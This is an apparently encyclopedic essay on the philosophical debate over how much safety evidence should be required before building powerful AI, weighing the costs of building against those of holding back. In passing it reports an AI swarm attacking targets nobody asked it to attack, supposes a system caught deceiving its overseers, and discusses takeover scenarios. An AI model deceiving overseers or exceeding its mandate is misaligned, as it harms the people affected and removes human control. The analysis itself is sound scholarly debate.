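# The symmetric stakes objection to demanding strong evidence before building powerful AI

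## What is the objection?

Powerful AI, meaning AI at or beyond the level of top human experts in most fields, could do enormous harm if its makers get it wrong. Many researchers, and some of the makers, therefore hold that nobody should build it without very strong evidence that it is safe. People who raise the symmetric stakes objection reply that not building it could be catastrophic too, because the world would lose the benefits, get its defences late, or leave the field to less careful developers. They argue that if high stakes call for strong evidence, people who want to hold back must provide as much of it as people who want to go ahead.

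The dispute rests on an older philosophical question about how much evidence a person needs before acting on a belief, and whether that amount depends on what could go wrong.

### The shipowner and the belt buckles

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford told the story of a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not well built, and has often needed repairs. The owner doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the day of departure he sincerely believes the ship is safe, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

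Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity is no excuse, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages, but he still holds the owner guilty and says he merely escaped detection. One might reply that the owner's fault was sending the ship out, not believing it was safe, since even a man certain of his ship can have it examined first. Clifford agrees that the owner had a duty to have the ship examined, but he doubts that someone already convinced can examine it fairly. He concludes that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

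Clifford does not say how much evidence is sufficient, and he applies his rule to village gossip as well as to ships. The American philosopher Richard Rudner tied the amount to the stakes in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that no evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we need much more confidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

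Rudner also considered a larger case, the first atomic bomb. He thought it would be instructive to know what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before setting it off, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur. He wondered why they had chosen that figure rather than a higher one, and whether anyone had put the question in this form.

Some of Rudner's contemporaries answered that a scientist need only report the probability of a hypothesis and can let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of 95 percent has already accepted the hypothesis that 95 percent is the right figure. Philosophers still dispute that reply, but their disagreement is mostly about belief. Rudner's critics can accept that stakes matter to decisions about how to act, including whether to build an AI system.

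The *evidential bar* for a claim is how probable the claim must be, or how well tested, before one may act on it. *Stakes-sensitivity* is Rudner's view that the bar depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The definition of the bar includes both probability and testing because two claims can be equally probable even when one is much better tested. An insurer might put the chance of a safe voyage at 90 percent for a ship that nobody has surveyed, based on other ships of its age, and also at 90 percent for a ship that five surveyors have thoroughly inspected. The second estimate rests on far more evidence, so one further survey should change it less.

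### From ships to AI developers

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applied the principle to AI, writing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He noted that NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put the real risk at about one in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price offered commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

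People have used this principle to justify demands of quite different strength. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a modest demand in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He thinks even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and precautions, and he leaves open what form they should take. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio demands more in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, asking for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about".

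Others would require the evidence before development goes ahead. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories, including Bengio and Hinton, want its development prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers see a significant chance that it will cause human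 extinction.

Some developers accept a version of the demand. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should treat the most advanced AI models as they treat airplanes. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine each model for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fell short. His condition applies to releasing a model, while the 2025 statement's applies to developing one. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) states the demand more generally, arguing that those who want to build AI with general intelligence have to show that the risks are manageable, and that their opponents do not have to show that they are unmanageable.

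The objection has these stronger forms as its target. Someone who asks only for more research has not yet told anybody to stop.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer deciding whether to build a system can make two mistakes. *Wrongly proceeding* means building the system when it is unsafe. *Wrongly holding back* means not building it when it would have been safe.

| | The system is in fact safe | The system is in fact unsafe |
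|---|---|---|
| **Build it** | The benefits arrive | Wrongly proceeding |
| **Do not build it** | Wrongly holding back | A catastrophe avoided |

Every decision rule trades one mistake against the other, and institutions make that trade differently. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, people have compared the two errors and decided which they would rather make. The objectors want to reconsider a similar judgment behind the demand on AI developers, that wrongly proceeding is so much worse than wrongly holding back that developers should accept a good deal of the second mistake to avoid the first.

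William James had made much the same argument against Clifford in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, where he quoted Clifford's rule and refused to follow it. James said that we have two separate duties as thinkers, to believe truth and to avoid error. A person who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. Clifford put avoiding error first, and James compared him to a general telling his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound.

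James limited his argument to choices that are forced, momentous and live. A choice is *forced* if there is no third option. Going out with an umbrella or without one is not forced, because one can stay at home, but accepting a truth or going without it is. A choice is *momentous* if it is a unique opportunity with a lot at stake, like an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. A choice that can be reversed later counts as trivial. A choice is *live* if the person deciding can take both possibilities seriously. When a choice meets all three conditions and the evidence cannot settle it, James argued, to "leave the question open" is itself a decision and runs its own risk of losing the truth. A man who puts off proposing until he is certain that the woman will prove an angel loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. On most scientific questions the choice is not forced,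 and there James was content to wait for the evidence, as Clifford would.

James was writing about religious faith, and he claimed a right to believe at one's own risk. Clifford's shipowner was ashore when his ship sank, so his belief had put other people at risk. The objectors apply James's form of argument to building powerful AI, which puts everyone at risk. They hold that not building it does too.

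### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the clearest recent statement of the idea that inaction is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since we are all on course to die anyway. He thinks developing AI is like a dangerous operation being considered by a patient with severe heart disease, who has no risk-free option. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

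In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that if one country stopped on its own, China would gain an enormous advantage.

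Put together with Rudner's principle, these claims give the following argument:

1. The worse it would be to act on a claim and be wrong, the stronger the evidence must be before anyone acts on it.
2. Not building powerful AI could be catastrophic, as building it could be.
3. So the decision not to build requires evidence as strong as the decision to build.
4. So the demand for very strong evidence gives no special reason to hold back.

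The first premise is stakes-sensitivity, which the objectors take from their opponents. The objectors need not believe it themselves, as long as the people demanding strong evidence do.

The second premise is an empirical claim that can be read in two ways. "Could be catastrophic" might mean only that the losses would be very large, or that they would be about as large as the losses from building an unsafe system. The words "as strong" in step 3 require the second reading. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, rejects this stronger claim in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), where she calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" next to those of regulating it too little.

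Step 3 also assumes that a decision not to build rests on some claim that could turn out false. That claim might be that the system would be unsafe, or only that we would lose less by waiting than we would risk by building now. A person could have good evidence for the second claim and hardly any for the first.

"Not building" is also ambiguous, since it can mean never building or not building yet. The prohibition in the 2025 statement is the second kind, because it ends when its conditions are met. Some objectors doubt that the difference would matter in practice. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably scare off the investors whose money drives AI progress, and that restarting would then be hard.

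Step 4 concerns only the reason against building powerful AI that was supposed to come from high stakes and thin evidence. If testers caught a particular system deceiving the people in charge of it, that would still be a reason not to build more like it, even if all four steps are correct.

### Three conclusions

People who accept the argument can draw different conclusions from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the bar for building is 99 percent confidence that a system is safe, and that a well-informed panel is 80 percent confident. Under the original demand, the developer must not build. The objectors point out that the panel is only 20 percent confident that the system is unsafe. If holding back also requires 99 percent confidence that it is the right decision, and it is right only if the system is unsafe, then the case for holding back falls further short of the bar than the case for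 building.

One conclusion is that neither building nor holding back has to meet a special demand for strong evidence. The developer then weighs the likely gains and losses of each choice in the ordinary way. That weighing can still favor caution, because a 20 percent chance of catastrophe may be a terrible bet even without a special demand for evidence. Bengio, for example, grants that slowing down might mean giving up extraordinary benefits, but judges that doubling human life expectancy quickly would not be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying.

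A second conclusion is that building powerful AI is better than holding back. The four steps support this only if the losses from holding back are also larger or more certain than those from building. wolajacy makes a similar claim, that never developing superintelligence would be worse than facing "even a moderate existential risk". Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive now, concludes that they can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, even on pessimistic assumptions about the danger. But under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

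The third conclusion is that neither choice is permitted. If both choices must meet a 99 percent threshold, the panel's figures are too low for either, even though the developer must either build or not build.

Clifford considered a related worry, that his rule would leave people afraid to act until they had checked everything themselves. He thought it would not. He wrote that we often have a duty to act on probabilities even though the evidence does not yet justify belief, because acting and watching what happens gives us evidence that may justify it later. His shipowner could have learned more safely by having the ship examined in port.

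## What might be lost by not building?

If the objectors ask for strong evidence before anyone holds back, they also need strong evidence for their second premise, that not building powerful AI could be catastrophic. They mostly have in mind deaths from diseases that AI could have cured and other disasters that AI could have helped prevent.

### The people who are dying now

Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He expects superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and return old people to youthful health. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

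Anyone who believes these forecasts may conclude that people who slow AI down are letting others die. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, says in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that supporters of faster development call these deaths the "invisible graveyard". Harris lost his mother to cancer, which kills almost 10 million people a year, and he doubts that AI can cure it.

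Of the 62 million people who die in a year, only some would live if powerful AI came sooner. The number depends on how good AI is at producing medicines and how long the medicines take to reach patients.

### What medical AI had achieved by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had helped scientists more than it had helped patients. When the philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million, according to Ord's early 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*. Hospitals also use AI to read scans. A 2025 study counted 950 AI medical devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 723 of them for radiology, according to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese survey of medical AI.

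AI has been slower to produce medicines. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), an anonymous tracker, listed no cured diseases when last checked on November 25, and neither US nor European regulators had approved an AI-discovered drug.

A new drug has to pass three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests whether it is safe in up to 100 people, Phase 2 whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 whether it works better than the alternative in up to 3,000. According to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass Phase 3. So six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

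Researchers at a 2026 cancer conference counted 117 AI-assisted treatments that had entered human trials, of which 60 had finished Phase 1 and only 8 had finished Phase 2 (IntuitionLabs, *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, 2026). The AI drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1, but Bilodeau warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) that this advantage might not last into later phases. Primack and Rychlewski report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) that reviewers in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The reviewers found that AI has become good at proposing drugs, but that these drugs have the same problems in Phase 2 as any others. Santoro (2026) adds that AI has changed the search for molecules, but that this search was never the expensive and failure-prone part of making a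 medicine.

A few candidates have got further. The nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Psoriasis is rarely fatal, and people disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

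Rentosertib is a better example, because AI chose both the biological target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. In a trial described in PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, doctors at 22 centers gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and lung function improved in those on the highest dose. A Phase 3 trial with 320 patients, each taking part for a year, began in September 2026.

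The best result so far came in August 2026, when Moderna and Merck announced that their cancer vaccine had met its main goal in a Phase 3 melanoma trial. The companies make the vaccine separately for each patient, and machine learning helps choose which features of the tumor to attack. The result is good evidence that AI can help seriously ill people, although AI did only one step of the work.

All this is rather weak evidence about powerful AI. The drugs now in late trials come from work that began years ago, around 2016 for zasocitinib, with much weaker systems than those of 2026. So the lack of an approved drug hardly refutes Amodei's forecast, but it doesn't support it either. The claim that AI will soon cure most diseases is at about the stage of a promising molecule with no Phase 2 results, which a company could not get approval to sell.

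There are also reasons to expect slow progress even with better AI. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, carries a mutation that raises her risk of cancer. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, summarized in AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she argues that trials, scarce biological data and ethical limits on experiments hold back cancer research in ways that do not apply to chess or coding. More capable AI could still make a large difference if it could predict which drugs will fail. At the FDA's pass rates, about 15 drugs enter trials for each one that gets through.

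### How many deaths would a delay cause?

Suppose that powerful AI comes one year later than it could have, and that everything after it also comes a year later, including the trials, the factories and the deliveries. The world then loses one year of the eventual benefit:

*deaths caused by the delay = deaths per year × (share that powerful AI would eventually prevent − share that other medicine would prevent by then anyway)*

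The length of the trials affects which people die because of the delay, but not how many. If treatments take ten years to reach patients, faster work this year cannot save anyone who dies today, but it might save people who would otherwise die in ten years.

The formula assumes that delaying AI by a year delays treatment by a year. That may be wrong if companies already have more candidate drugs than they can test. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares AI drug discovery to a Ferrari that gets through the queue at a slow toll booth no sooner than an old Toyota. If he is right, a one-year delay in AI might delay treatment by much less than a year.

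Suppose that powerful AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths in a given year, and that other medicine would by then prevent a fifth. A year's delay would then cause about 19 million deaths. If powerful AI would add only 10 percentage points to what other medicine achieves, and only half of the delay reached patients, the figure would be about 3 million. It would reach the full 62 million only if AI would end death altogether, nothing else would help, and every day lost in AI were a day lost in medicine. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the true figure could be well outside the range of 3 to 19 million.

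Counting deaths can also exaggerate the benefit. A complete cure for cancer would prevent about a sixth of the world's deaths, but an 80-year-old who survives cancer may die of heart disease soon afterward. The gain in years of life is much larger if AI can slow aging, but that part of the forecast has the least evidence.

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level generality would quickly reduce death rates, because their medicines would have to pass long trials and then be distributed worldwide. In his basic model, however, death rates drop as soon as someone successfully launches superintelligence.

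Trials can go faster when governments want them to. Ord recalls that the quickest vaccine before Covid took ten years to develop, while several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Governments and companies did this without powerful AI, and they could try to do the same for other diseases while AI development slows.

How much medicine would achieve without powerful AI depends on what people refrain from building. The 2025 statement against superintelligence would not restrict AlphaFold or the models already in use. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argues that we can cure cancer without powerful AI, so we need not choose between racing ahead and stopping completely. The post itself gives more weight to speed, arguing that anyone who thought we might cure cancer by 2200 should expect AI to have a good chance of curing it sooner. If specialized systems would otherwise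 need until 2200, the loss from never building powerful AI would be far greater than the loss from a short delay, because it would recur every year for generations.

Bostrom accepts that specialized systems might produce effective anti-aging treatments, and says it could then make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence. He finds this more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. The medical case for haste depends heavily on how much specialized systems can achieve, and no one has good evidence about that.

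### Defences against other disasters

Powerful AI might also protect people from war, pandemics and cyberattacks. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence, if its aims matched ours, could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-made AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

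The value of such protection depends on the *background hazard*, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than the AI in question. The higher it is, the more dangerous it is to wait. The best-known estimates for catastrophes that threaten all of humanity are Toby Ord's. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 1 in 6 over the next 100 years. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) gives his figures for AI and pandemics, and the wiki page *Toby Ord* adds those for nuclear war and climate change.

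| Risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | Changes by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong aims | 1 in 10 | Language models were less like agents than the systems he had feared, but companies were racing harder |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Vaccines came faster, but language models could help more people make pathogens |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Higher, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last US–Russian arms treaty about to expire |
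| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Lower, because the most extreme emissions and warming looked less likely |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | No separate revision |

Excluding the risk from AI, the total is about 7 percent per century, or roughly 1 in 1,400 a year if spread evenly. Engineered pandemics alone come to about 1 in 3,000 a year. These numbers are one careful person's judgment, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that he meant them to show only the right order of magnitude. AI could reduce the risks by at most these amounts, and probably by less, since it is unlikely to remove them completely. Nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people, but Ord knows of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals would lead to extinction.

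Some of the dangers come from AI progress itself. Ord notes that very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but that language models increase the number who could. A comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Amodei describes an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

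An objector who counts protection against such attacks as a benefit of building AI also has to count the attacks as a harm. Only a net benefit can be a reason to go ahead, and it is hard to know whether there is one. A defender who finds a software flaw still has to get everyone to install the fix, because an attacker needs only one computer without it.

The stage at which development stops also matters. Bostrom thinks that AI just short of human-level generality could spread the ability to make biological weapons, allow huge swarms of armed drones, or raise the risk of a major war, so he wants any pause at that stage to be short. Stopping much earlier would leave fewer of these threats to defend against, but existing models already pose threats, and a halt now would leave those models in use.

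People can also build good defences without powerful AI. Ord recommends machines that sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which could detect an unknown virus in wastewater before anyone falls ill. He also recommends better air filters and a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs and may be safe for skin and eyes. These work against a wide range of pathogens, and research on them does not help attackers. A pause would be less dangerous if governments paid for these defences while it lasted.

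A careful developer that holds back may also lose its lead to a less careful one. The world would then face the dangers of powerful AI anyway, with fewer precautions.

### Which losses are comparable to extinction?

On the higher of the two illustrative figures, a delay of one or two years would mean the loss of 19 to 38 million lives. That is on the scale of Covid, which by Ord's figure killed more than 25 million people, but much smaller than extinction. At the present rate, it would take about 130 years for deaths to equal today's population of eight billion, and most people alive today would still be alive to benefit after a short delay.

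Never building powerful AI is harder to compare with extinction, because the comparison depends on whose interests count. On a *person-affecting view*, the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. Extinction would take away the remaining years of everyone alive today, which Bostrom puts at 40 on average. If AI would have given them another ten or twenty healthy years, never building it would be bad for them, but clearly less bad than extinction. If it would have given them many centuries, as Bostrom supposes in his calculation of life expectancy, never building it would be the greater loss.

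On an *impersonal view*, all future lives count, including those that exist only because of what we decide. Extinction would then be far worse than a world without powerful AI, where people would still have children and try to cure diseases by other means. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for leaving future generations out of his calculation even though many people alive today care about them. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

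*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends the opposite side. Its author agrees that AI replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but argues that intelligent life from Earth could still spread through the universe. On this view, the worst outcome of building AI looks more like the bounded losses from delay. The argument works only if a future without humans would be worth having, and it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that leaves neither humans nor AI behind.

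A permanent decision not to build powerful AI could still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if humanity could not reach its potential without it, but nobody has shown that this is true.

The loss of defences is different, because a pandemic that AI would have stopped could itself cause extinction. If an engineered pandemic would kill everyone, a 1 in 3,000 chance of one each year would amount to an average of about 2.7 million deaths a year, close to the lower figure for delayed medicine. On an impersonal view, the same risk would count for much more. However, AI would prevent only part of this risk and may already be adding to it.

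The evidence is strongest for the deaths, which happen every day, and weaker for the claim that powerful AI would prevent many of them. The evidence for Ord's risk estimates is weaker still, and AI could raise or lower those risks overall. Amodei is among the most optimistic about AI's medical benefits, yet he wants to slow down because he thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

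## Do high stakes on both sides raise the bar for both choices?

Suppose the objectors are right that never building powerful AI could be a catastrophe. Their third step says that holding back then requires evidence as strong as building does. We can test this step with the simplest case, in which a developer must either build a system now or never build it, which James calls a forced choice. Real developers can usually wait and learn more, but the simple case shows how the evidence needed to build relates to the evidence needed to hold back.

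### The threshold for building

Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe. Compared with never building it, a safe system brings a gain of *B* and an unsafe one a loss of *L*. So *B* is the cost of wrongly holding back, and *L* is the cost of wrongly proceeding. If never building counts as zero, the expected value of building is

*pB − (1 − p)L*

Building has the better expected outcome when this is greater than zero, which is true when

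*p > L / (L + B)*

The fraction on the right is the *threshold*, the probability of safety above which proceeding is the better bet. Holding back is better when the probability of safety is below the threshold, or equivalently, when the probability that the system is *unsafe* is more than *B / (L + B)*.

| Cost of wrongly proceeding, compared with wrongly holding back | Build if the system is at least this likely to be safe | Hold back if it is at least this likely to be unsafe |
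|---|---|---|
| One third as large | 25% | 75% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% | 20% |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 1% |

The two bars in each row add up to 100 percent, so raising one lowers the other. Anyone who requires 99 percent confidence before building is therefore willing to hold back on a 1 percent chance of danger. The objectors' third step requires 99 percent in both columns, which no values of *B* and *L* give.

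The threshold also doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so a decision about the survival of the species can have the same threshold as a decision about taking a raincoat. If *L* and *B* are both 1,000 times larger, the threshold becomes 1,000*L* / (1,000*L* + 1,000*B*), which still equals *L* / (*L* + *B*).

This is consistent with Rudner's view that we need more confidence that a drug is not toxic than that belt buckles are not faulty. Throwing away a good batch of medicine is far less bad than poisoning the people who take a bad one, whereas throwing away good buckles is about as bad as selling faulty ones. We need more confidence about the drug because of this imbalance. The objection's first premise, that worse mistakes need stronger evidence, is therefore true only if the harm from the opposite mistake stays the same.

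In the earlier example, a panel was 80 percent confident that a system was safe. The table shows that members who share this confidence should disagree about building only if they disagree about how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. They should build if wrongly proceeding is less than four times as bad as wrongly holding back, and hold back if it is more. Someone who thinks the stakes are equal should be willing to build at 51 percent confidence, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. Few people who talk of catastrophe on both sides would build at those odds, which suggests that they don't think the two are equally bad.

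*B* already includes the people who will die of diseases that AI could have cured, so citing their deaths as a separate reason to demand more evidence from those who hold back counts the same loss twice. A bleak future without AI also makes *L* smaller, because a catastrophe takes less from people who, like Bostrom's heart patient, had little to lose.

An evidential bar can require a high enough chance of success or more investigation before acting, and a forced choice also rules out the second requirement. If a shipowner has to sail now or never, he should treat a surveyed ship and an unsurveyed one alike when both are equally likely to arrive, since he has no time for another inspection.

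### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom measures the stakes in years of life. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, so people live another 1,400 years on average. He also assumes that everyone dies immediately if it fails.

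So *L* is 40 years, *B* is 1,360 years, and the threshold is 40/1,400, or about 3 percent. Launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97 percent.

That limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, perhaps because aging turns out to be hard to treat, which lowers the limit to 33 percent. The same calculation gives limits for smaller gains.

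| Average years left if superintelligence succeeds | Years gained | Highest risk of extinction at which life expectancy still rises |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 2% |
| 45 | 5 | 11% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 1,400 | 1,360 | 97% |

Bostrom's general formula lets life after superintelligence be better as well as longer. With *m* for the yearly risk of death, *q* for the quality of life, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the risk must be less than

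*1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀)*

If life became twice as good, a gain of 20 years would justify a risk of up to 67 percent instead of 33. For a gain of 1,360 years, the limit would rise only from 97 percent to almost 99.

Nobody has good evidence that AI can stop aging, but even a skeptic can get a high limit. Suppose you think there is only a 10 percent chance that a successful superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, and that otherwise it would add nothing to their 40. The average is then 176 years, and the limit is still 77 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, the limit is 25 percent. These limits depend mostly on a small probability of a very long life, and people are bad at estimating such probabilities.

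Other assumptions matter more. In the simple model, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, and in his later models Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year as a middle value. Putting that rate into the simple model lowers the limit from 97 percent to 44 percent.

In the model, 1,400 years are also worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. But the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics lowers the result only slightly, from 97 percent to about 93. A person who thought that years after 70 added almost nothing to a life would reach a very different answer, because the average person can already expect to live about that long. Bostrom rejects that view. He thinks people hold it because old age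 now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve.

"Never" is also a strong assumption. If ordinary medicine had a 50 percent chance of giving people alive today the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, they would have 720 years left on average, and the limit would be 49 percent.

The model also caps the loss from failure at 40 years, while the gain from success can be centuries. The loss would have no such cap if an AI with the wrong aims could keep people alive in misery, or if a few people could use it to dominate everyone else forever. A failure as bad as losing 1,360 good years would bring the threshold back to 50 percent. Bostrom notes that the model also errs in the other direction, because AI with the wrong aims might not kill everyone. In that case, the tolerable chance of such an AI is higher than that of extinction.

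Averages can hide other things that people care about. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. One critic pointed out that, on that reading, a plan certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would come out about even with leaving everyone alone, just as a 97 percent risk of extinction does. Most people would find the plan monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the 97 percent risk of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy if the risk was below 97 percent, not that a risk that high was acceptable.

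I think that reply is fair, but it leaves the model with a modest role.

The symmetric stakes objection shows that the danger of building powerful AI has to be weighed against the stakes of not building it, but it does not establish how much danger people should accept. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", partly because nobody controls the timing of superintelligence and trying to change it could have other effects.

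### Counting future generations

All these figures are based on the person-affecting view, which leaves out future generations. In 2003 Bostrom also made estimates using the impersonal view, and these are far larger. He estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at a time, so more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling it.

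Despite this argument for speed, Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A delay loses a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if humanity's future lasted only one billion years, one percentage point of the chance of having that future would be worth 1 percent of a billion years, or ten million years. Both stakes are astronomical, so the answer depends on their ratio.

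His two papers are consistent. In 2003 he had already said that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance speed against safety, since people alive today might die before the benefits arrived.

The ten-million-year figure applies to delay, though, and the impersonal view gives much less guidance about never building. If extinction is worth nothing, the threshold is the value of a future without powerful AI divided by the value of a future in which AI succeeds. If people could settle the galaxies without powerful AI, that fraction would be close to 1, and building would require near certainty of success. If they would stay on Earth until some disaster killed them, it would be close to zero, and even a very dangerous attempt might be worth making. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The impersonal view therefore supports a demand like the 2025 statement's, which ends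 when its conditions are met, much more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett compares three moral perspectives and concludes that only one clearly favors a significant delay for the sake of alignment, the work of giving AI the aims its makers intend. He doesn't find that perspective compelling.

Barnett later set out the challenge in more detail, arguing that an AI takeover might leave a large civilization of AIs that could be conscious and have lives worth living. The usual case for delay, he says, instead treats a takeover like an asteroid that destroys all complex life. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally should not assume that a future is worthless just because the beings in it are not human. Barnett concludes that many people who argue for delay on utilitarian grounds are really relying on a preference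 for the human species.

Barnett says that if the concern is instead for people alive today, AI's benefits to them count as well. In his example, AI has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, would die during the pause. Barnett compares that with the one percentage point of risk the pause would remove, and concludes that the pause would do people alive now more harm than good.

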